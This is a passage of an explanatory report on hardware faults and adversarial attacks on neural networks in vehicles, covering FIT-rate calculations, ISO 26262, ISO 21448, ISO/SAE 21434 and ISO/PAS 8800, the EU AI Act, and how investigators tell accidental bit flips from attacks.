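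Training a network to resist input attacks may make it less tolerant of faults. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with and without adversarial examples. They set random weights to zero, in steps of 10%, to simulate stuck-at-zero faults. The adversarially trained network lost accuracy sooner, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. This may be because damaged weights more easily disrupt a decision boundary carefully placed to resist attacks, but the experiment didn't test this. The adversarially trained network also had five extra rounds of training, which could account for part of the difference.

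The study also tested pruning, which deletes the smallest weights to save memory and energy. With 40% of the remaining weights faulty, the unpruned network averaged 70.4% accuracy and a network pruned by 40% averaged 93.6%. But a network pruned by 80% did no better than the unpruned one, and results varied widely. The unpruned network's standard deviation was 31 points over five runs, so its average is uncertain by about 14 points. These results give no good reason to prefer pruned or unpruned networks for fault tolerance.

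Fault rates of 20% or more are also far higher than a working chip should have, and sticking a weight at zero can't make it huge, as flipping a bit in its exponent can. The result is a reason to test how adversarially trained networks handle hardware faults before using them in a car, but it doesn't show that they would fail more often in one.

The table summarises how each protection performs, assuming that the attacker knows about it.

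| Protection | Hardware faults | Sensor noise | Chosen bit flips | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Corrects single flips in memory, not wrong calculations | No effect | Makes attacks slower and harder | No effect |
| Several copies with a vote | Very effective if errors are independent | No effect if all copies use the same picture | Attacker must corrupt at least two copies | No effect with identical networks, some with different ones |
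| Hardened latches | About 100 times fewer latch failures | No effect | No effect on flips in main memory | No effect |
| Screening | Removes many defective chips, doesn't prevent soft errors | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Range checks and Ranger | Stop most very large errors | Little effect | Miss changes within the normal range | Little effect |
| Checksums | Catch many large errors, miss small ones | No effect | Catch many if the sums are stored, but miss flips that cancel | No effect |
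| LM-Fix | Catches 91% to 99.8% of single flips in weights | No effect | Caught two known attacks, untested against one designed to evade it | No effect |
| BARE-AI | Catches about 91% of single flips, with frequent false alarms | Not tested | Caught at least 93.8% in its designers' tests | Not tested |
| Comparing sensors | Catches large errors that affect one sensor | Helps unless both sensors suffer | Limits errors in one sensor's data | Limits the damage unless the attacker fools both sensors |
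| Denoising | No effect | Helps, but removes detail | No effect | Weak |
| Training on noise | Not tested | Helps most with similar noise | Not tested | Helps only against very small attacks |
| Training on attacks | May reduce tolerance | Helps with noise, harms performance in fog and low contrast | Not tested | Most effective of these methods, but lowers accuracy |
| Training on bit errors | Helps | Not tested | Partial protection in some networks | Not tested |

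## How do reliability calculations and safety standards treat accidents and attacks?

Reliability engineers give each kind of accident a rate, add up the rates, and check the total against a target. Nobody can give an attack such a rate, so security engineers assess how easy it would be and how much harm it would do. The car industry has separate standards for the two methods, and some cases don't clearly fall under either.

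### A worked example

Take an imaginary car chip with 1,000 FIT of soft errors. It runs a network with a propagation probability of 0.0025, the figure reported earlier for an 8-bit ResNet-50. The rate of wrong decisions is

1,000 FIT × 0.0025 = 2.5 FIT

That probability comes from flipping single bits. In the neutron-beam study described earlier, a more realistic mix of faults did 8.66 times as much harm to one object detector. If the same were true here, the rate would be

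2.5 FIT × 8.66 ≈ 22 FIT

These numbers are only an illustration, because the 1,000 FIT is invented and the factor of 8.66 comes from a different network. But they show how much the result depends on the choice of fault model. The first result is a quarter of the car industry's strictest target, 10 FIT, and the second is more than twice that target.

*API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) also accounts for exposure, the chance that a program encounters a fault. For example, a program that never uses floating-point numbers has no exposure to a defect in the floating-point circuits.

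Exposure is harder to estimate for permanent faults, because it depends on which part of the chip does each calculation. Omland and colleagues describe a chip with 512 multiplier grids, one of them defective. If the chip spreads the work over all the grids, each calculation has a 1 in 512 chance of landing on the defective one. If it keeps the work within the group of 16 that contains the defective grid, the chance is 1 in 16. An engineer who doesn't know how the chip schedules its work can give only a range for the exposure.

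### What the 10 FIT limit covers

The limit comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for dangerous malfunctions. It sorts safety requirements into four levels, A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. The table combines the targets listed in In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) and chipmaker Infineon's technical note *AURIX™ MCU*.

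| Level | Rate of hazards from random hardware failures | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10 FIT | At least 99% | At least 90% |
| C | Below 100 FIT | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| B (recommended only) | Below 100 FIT | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| A | No target | No target | No target |

Li and colleagues treat 10 FIT as a limit on soft errors in the whole chip. The standard's target instead covers both permanent and passing faults in all the hardware that could cause a particular hazard, such as the car steering by itself. But it counts only failures that violate a safety goal, which is a requirement to prevent that hazard.

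The 2.5 and 22 FIT figures therefore can't yet be compared with the target. An engineer would first have to multiply them by the chance that a wrong decision causes the hazard, which is often small because most brief errors do no harm. If one wrong decision in 20 caused it, 22 FIT would become 1.1. The engineer would then add the rates of permanent faults and of failures in every other part involved. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the rest of the hardware.

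The 10 FIT limit is also somewhat flexible. Infineon's note calls the table a "possible source" for a company's targets. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) allows a second method, in which engineers examine each cause of a hazard separately without calculating a total.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that can't lead directly to a hazard. Texas Instruments (2021) gives a total failure rate of 19.31 FIT for one of its car chips, the TCAN1167-Q1. Of this, 19.08 FIT is safety-related, and 3.67 FIT counts towards the hazard rate. The metric is therefore 1 − 3.67/19.08, or about 81%. This is below even the 90% for level B, although a carmaker can add protection outside the chip. Soft errors make up only 1.2 of the 19.31 FIT, so a calculation based on them alone would miss most of this chip's failures.

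### How protections enter the calculation

In Compliance works through an example with electric power steering. The circuit that drives the steering motor fails at 28 FIT, and a safety mechanism that checks the motor current catches 90% of these failures. The other 10%, or 2.8 FIT, counts in full towards the target.

The 25.2 FIT of faults that the check normally catches can still cause a hazard if the check itself has already failed. If the relay that cuts the motor's power fails unnoticed at a rate of 100 FIT, and nobody tests it during the car's 9,500 hours of use, such a fault would coincide with a failed relay at an average rate of about 0.01 FIT. Almost all the remaining risk therefore comes from faults the check can't detect.

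The same reasoning applies to a neural network. The range check by Li and colleagues caught 92.5% of the flips that changed an answer, which would reduce 22 FIT to about 1.6. But they measured that percentage with single-bit flips, so if those are a poor model of real faults, the 92.5% is as doubtful as the 0.0025. The check must also act in time, because ISO does not count a mechanism in these metrics if it controls a fault too slowly to prevent the hazard.

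In Compliance also lists general weaknesses of such calculations. Failure data for electronic parts vary widely, analysts tend to assume that failures are independent when they aren't, and the method leaves out design mistakes. The article calls the result "merely a structured record of the analyst's best understanding".

### From one car to a million

Even 10 FIT adds up across a fleet. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would have 10 × 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 × 400 = 4 hazards a year, such as unwanted steering, though not all of these would end in a crash. In the same fleet, 2.5 FIT means one wrong decision a year and 22 FIT means about nine. The risk to an individual owner is small. At 10 FIT, a car has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of a hazard over 9,500 hours of driving.

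According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), aviation's strictest safety level corresponds to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or 1 FIT. That is a tenth of the car industry's target.

A single rate can also hide changes over time. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the 2018 edition of the car standard, ISO 26262, uses an average over the vehicle's working life. A part with 1 FIT for the first four-fifths of its life and 46 FIT for the last fifth would average 10 FIT, even though old cars would be far more dangerous than new ones. ISO 26262 assumes a constant rate for each component, according to *SISSA* (2024), a study of monitoring inside cars. *SISSA* instead uses a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first, then rare, then common again as parts wear out. This curve is closer to what ByteDance saw in its ageing GPUs.

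### Why an attack has no such rate

The calculation above works because neutrons strike bits regardless of which ones matter. An attacker can choose bit flips that a check misses, so the 92.5% is a poor measure of protection against attacks.

Accidents in different cars are also mostly independent, whereas an attack that works on one car usually works on every car with the same software. This makes an average a poor guide to the risk of attack, even if the probability has been guessed correctly. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack on a whole fleet of a million cars, the average is 1,000 cars a year, but the number would be zero in nearly every year and a million in about one year in 1,000.

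The guess has little basis, for the reasons given in the first section. How often people attack depends on what they could gain and which systems they can reach, and a new wireless connection can suddenly change that.

Some researchers still try to combine the two risks. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) models hardware failures with a bathtub curve and links them to security risk using a copula, a formula that joins two probability distributions and specifies how they depend on each other. This could help show how a failed part makes an attack easier, but the result can be no better than the attack probabilities supplied to the model.

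### Rating feasibility and impact

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, uses ratings instead of rates. Engineers list the ways an attacker could cause a given harm, called attack paths, and rate how feasible each one is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the four levels:

- high, if the attack takes little effort
- medium, if it takes moderate effort
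- low, if it takes a lot of effort
- very low, if it takes a very large effort

One way to judge the effort an attack requires is to score five factors: time, skill, knowledge of the system, opportunity for access, and equipment. Another uses a standard scoring system for known software flaws. The third and crudest is based only on access, which ranges from attacks over a network to those that need physical contact. itemis' *Attack feasibility*, a glossary entry from a software company, explains that the easiest attack path determines the overall rating. Engineers then use a table to find the risk level from this rating and the expected harm.

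Suppose an attacker could corrupt a car's network in two ways. The first is rated "low" because it requires opening the computer and studying its memory for weeks. The second is rated "high" because it uses a published tool over the car's wireless connection. The overall rating is therefore "high". If the manufacturer closes the wireless route, the overall rating drops to "low".

Feasibility ratings for attacks don't add up as failure rates do. Ten faults of 1 FIT each use the entire 10 FIT target, but ten attack paths each rated "low" still get an overall rating of "low", even though an attacker has ten chances to find one that works. Ratings can also go out of date quickly. A manufacturer that had rated Rowhammer on GPUs as barely feasible after *GPUHammer* would have had to redo the analysis a year later, after *GPUThor*.

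### Should testers look for the average case or the worst?

Michael Kläs and colleagues are among those who want average-case figures for neural networks. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), which builds on their earlier proposal, points out that safety standards set no failure rates for software because software faults are systematic, so a program with a bug fails whenever the conditions for that bug arise. But a learned component's mistakes still contribute to how often the whole system fails, so the paper proposes setting a target failure rate for the component and testing whether the component meets it. If the target has to be much looser than hardware targets, manufacturers would also have to show that they had removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

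The omission that Kläs and colleagues want to correct is large. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, confirms that systematic failures don't count towards the hardware metrics. In the earlier example, a network missed an object in one frame per million, which came to about 72 million FIT. None of those misses would count towards the 10 FIT limit, because the chip had worked correctly.

Ford and colleagues also favoured more average-case testing. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence against attacks test it on ordinary corruptions too, using collections such as ImageNet-C. Engineers can use an average-case test to find which problems cause the most failures, provided the test resembles real driving. Measuring rare failures this way takes a very long time, though. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 10 FIT takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years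 of continuous driving for one car. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would take nine months, but the public would already be using them.

The case for worst-case testing is that a search can find dangerous errors that random tests miss. Jha and colleagues made this argument for accidental faults, after random injections caused no hazards and their search found 460. Sutton and colleagues made a similar point about attacks on images, because random noise rarely exposed errors that an attacker could find easily. The main objection is that a search shows only that an error exists. A team that fixes the worst cases first may spend its effort on errors that would never occur by accident. Training against attacks can also make a network perform worse in fog.

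*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* argues for a third kind of test, on inputs unlike the training data. An ordinary test set leaves these inputs out, though they needn't be the worst possible ones.

Whether worst-case tests or average fault rates matter more depends on who can reach the component. Anyone beside a road can put a pattern in front of a camera, so a neural network that processes camera images needs worst-case tests. If a car's computer runs only the manufacturer's code, an attacker must break in before flipping any bits, so the average rate of accidental flips is a better measure of everyday risk. Searching for the most damaging flips is still an efficient way to find design flaws, such as a single weight with too much influence.

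### Which standard covers what?

Four documents from ISO, the international standards body, divide the causes of a wrong output in a car.

| Document | What it covers | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A neutron flips a weight | 2018 edition, with a draft of the third out for ballot |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of sensors and algorithms when nothing has broken | A network misses a pedestrian in the dark | 2022 edition |
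| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Someone flips chosen bits | First edition, 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including hardware errors | A trained network gives unsafe outputs | First edition, 2024, due for revision |

Under this division, ISO 21448 covers normal sensor noise, while ISO 26262 covers broken sensors. The hardware part of ISO 26262 explicitly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it is working as designed.

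ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI (ISO, 2024). It doesn't set detailed requirements for every network because, according to the introduction in ISO's preview of the document, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, each manufacturer has to make its own argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough.

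Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 was not enough because it assumes that software gives the same output for the same input, and machine learning breaks this assumption. This explanation is doubtful, because a finished network on a healthy chip usually does give the same output for the same input. The bigger difficulty, which the article also mentions, is that no engineer wrote down the rules the network follows, so nobody can check them line by line.

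All four documents predate much of the recent research on bit flips, and revisions will take time. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the new hardware part of ISO 26262 on 14 October 2026. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and its records list two earlier projects to revise that document as abandoned. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the group responsible for ISO/SAE 21434, expected work on a second edition to begin in 2026 and last at least three years (*Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, 2025). The group plans more guidance for suppliers who have only partial information, such as a chipmaker that doesn't know which car will use its accelerator.

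### Aviation and the EU AI Act

Aviation's existing software rules rely on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which doesn't work for learned weights. EASA, the European regulator, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works alongside people. The guidance replaces part of that tracing with "learning assurance", a set of checks on the training data, the training process and the finished model. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process for certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

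Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both accidents and attacks, in separate paragraphs. One requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The other, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, requires measures against attacks where appropriate, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data or pre-trained components. Neither paragraph sets a failure rate. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks.

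These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The law firm Freshfields gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. Article 15 will mostly not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

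### A bit flip that someone may have caused

The standards classify cases by cause, which investigators often don't know. A bit flip in a weight is a random hardware failure under ISO 26262 if a neutron caused it, but it falls under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker caused it using Rowhammer. Similarly, a network's misreading of a sign falls under ISO 21448 if dirt caused it, but may be an attack if a sticker did.

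The classification affects what the manufacturer does next. After a neutron strike, reloading the weights is enough, and the expected failure rate already includes such events. After an attack, the manufacturer has to find the weakness and update every car, because the attacker can use it again. If the manufacturer mistakes an attack for an accident, the whole fleet stays exposed. The opposite mistake leads to a long and pointless search for an attacker.

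Protection against accidental faults can also help attackers. When error-correcting code (ECC) memory detects two flipped bits in a word, the system usually stops the program, and a self-driving car may then pull over. A safety engineer would count this as a success, but an attacker who can cause double flips at will could use it to stop cars on a motorway.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't bring safety and security analysis together. Its introduction lists related publications, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but no cybersecurity standard. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity, but an engineer who wants to cover a bit flip of unknown origin still has to carry out both analyses and compare them.

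### Telling an accident from an attack

An investigator would naturally start with the error logs. A memory with 1,000 FIT of soft errors should have one about every 114 years of operation. The odds of three independent errors in the same hour would be less than one in a billion billion, so an investigator who finds three corrected flips in an hour can practically rule out chance particle strikes. But a failing memory module can also produce many errors in an hour. Logs don't record silent errors, and an attacker who controls the software may be able to delete the logs.

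Repeating the computation can narrow the causes further. If a healthy chip produces the same wrong output from the recorded picture, the problem is in the picture or the network. If only the original chip produces the error, and still does after a restart, a permanent defect is likely. If the error never returns, it could have been caused by a particle strike or an attack that has ended. An error that appears in many cars soon after one software update suggests an attack or a bug.

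The location of bit flips helps distinguish an attack from an accident mainly when there are several flips. In a network with 8-bit weights, one random flip in eight hits a top bit, so a single flip there is weak evidence of an attack. The chance that 13 random flips would all hit top bits is about one in 550 billion. However, investigators usually examine a chip because something went wrong, and harmful flips tend to be in important bits whether or not anyone chose them. In a floating-point network, even an accidental flip that ruins the output will probably be in the top exponent bit.

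Investigators who suspect a Rowhammer attack can also test the memory cell. Weak cells tend to stay weak, so if repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows flips the same bit again, Rowhammer is a plausible cause. This wouldn't prove intent, since an ordinary program could in principle read those rows often enough to flip the bit. Investigators also need to know which bit flipped. If a car reloads its network's weights to recover quickly, that information is lost unless the car first saves a list of the differences between the corrupted and original weights.

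Comparing a car's sensors can show that a camera image is suspect but not why, since glare, a broken camera and an adversarial pattern could all make the camera disagree with the radar. Records from other cars are more useful for finding the cause. If one car's camera fails everywhere, the camera is probably faulty, but if many cars misread the same sign, something about the sign is responsible, and the sign can be inspected.

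*SISSA* tries to distinguish hardware failures from attacks automatically by monitoring the messages that a car's computers send one another. It models hardware failures with an assumed mathematical curve, so good results would not guarantee that it can recognise real failures. It could also miss a flipped bit in a neural network's weights, because a wrong steering command can have the same format and timing as a correct one.

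Investigators have to weigh even strong evidence against how common each cause is. Suppose a pattern of flips is 100 times as likely under an attack as under an accident. If accidental flips outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one, an accident is still 100 times as likely as an attack. If they outnumber attacks by only ten to one, an attack is ten times as likely as an accident. Beam tests can help investigators estimate the number of accidents, but the number of attacks is unknown, which is also why engineers can't give attacks a rate in FIT.
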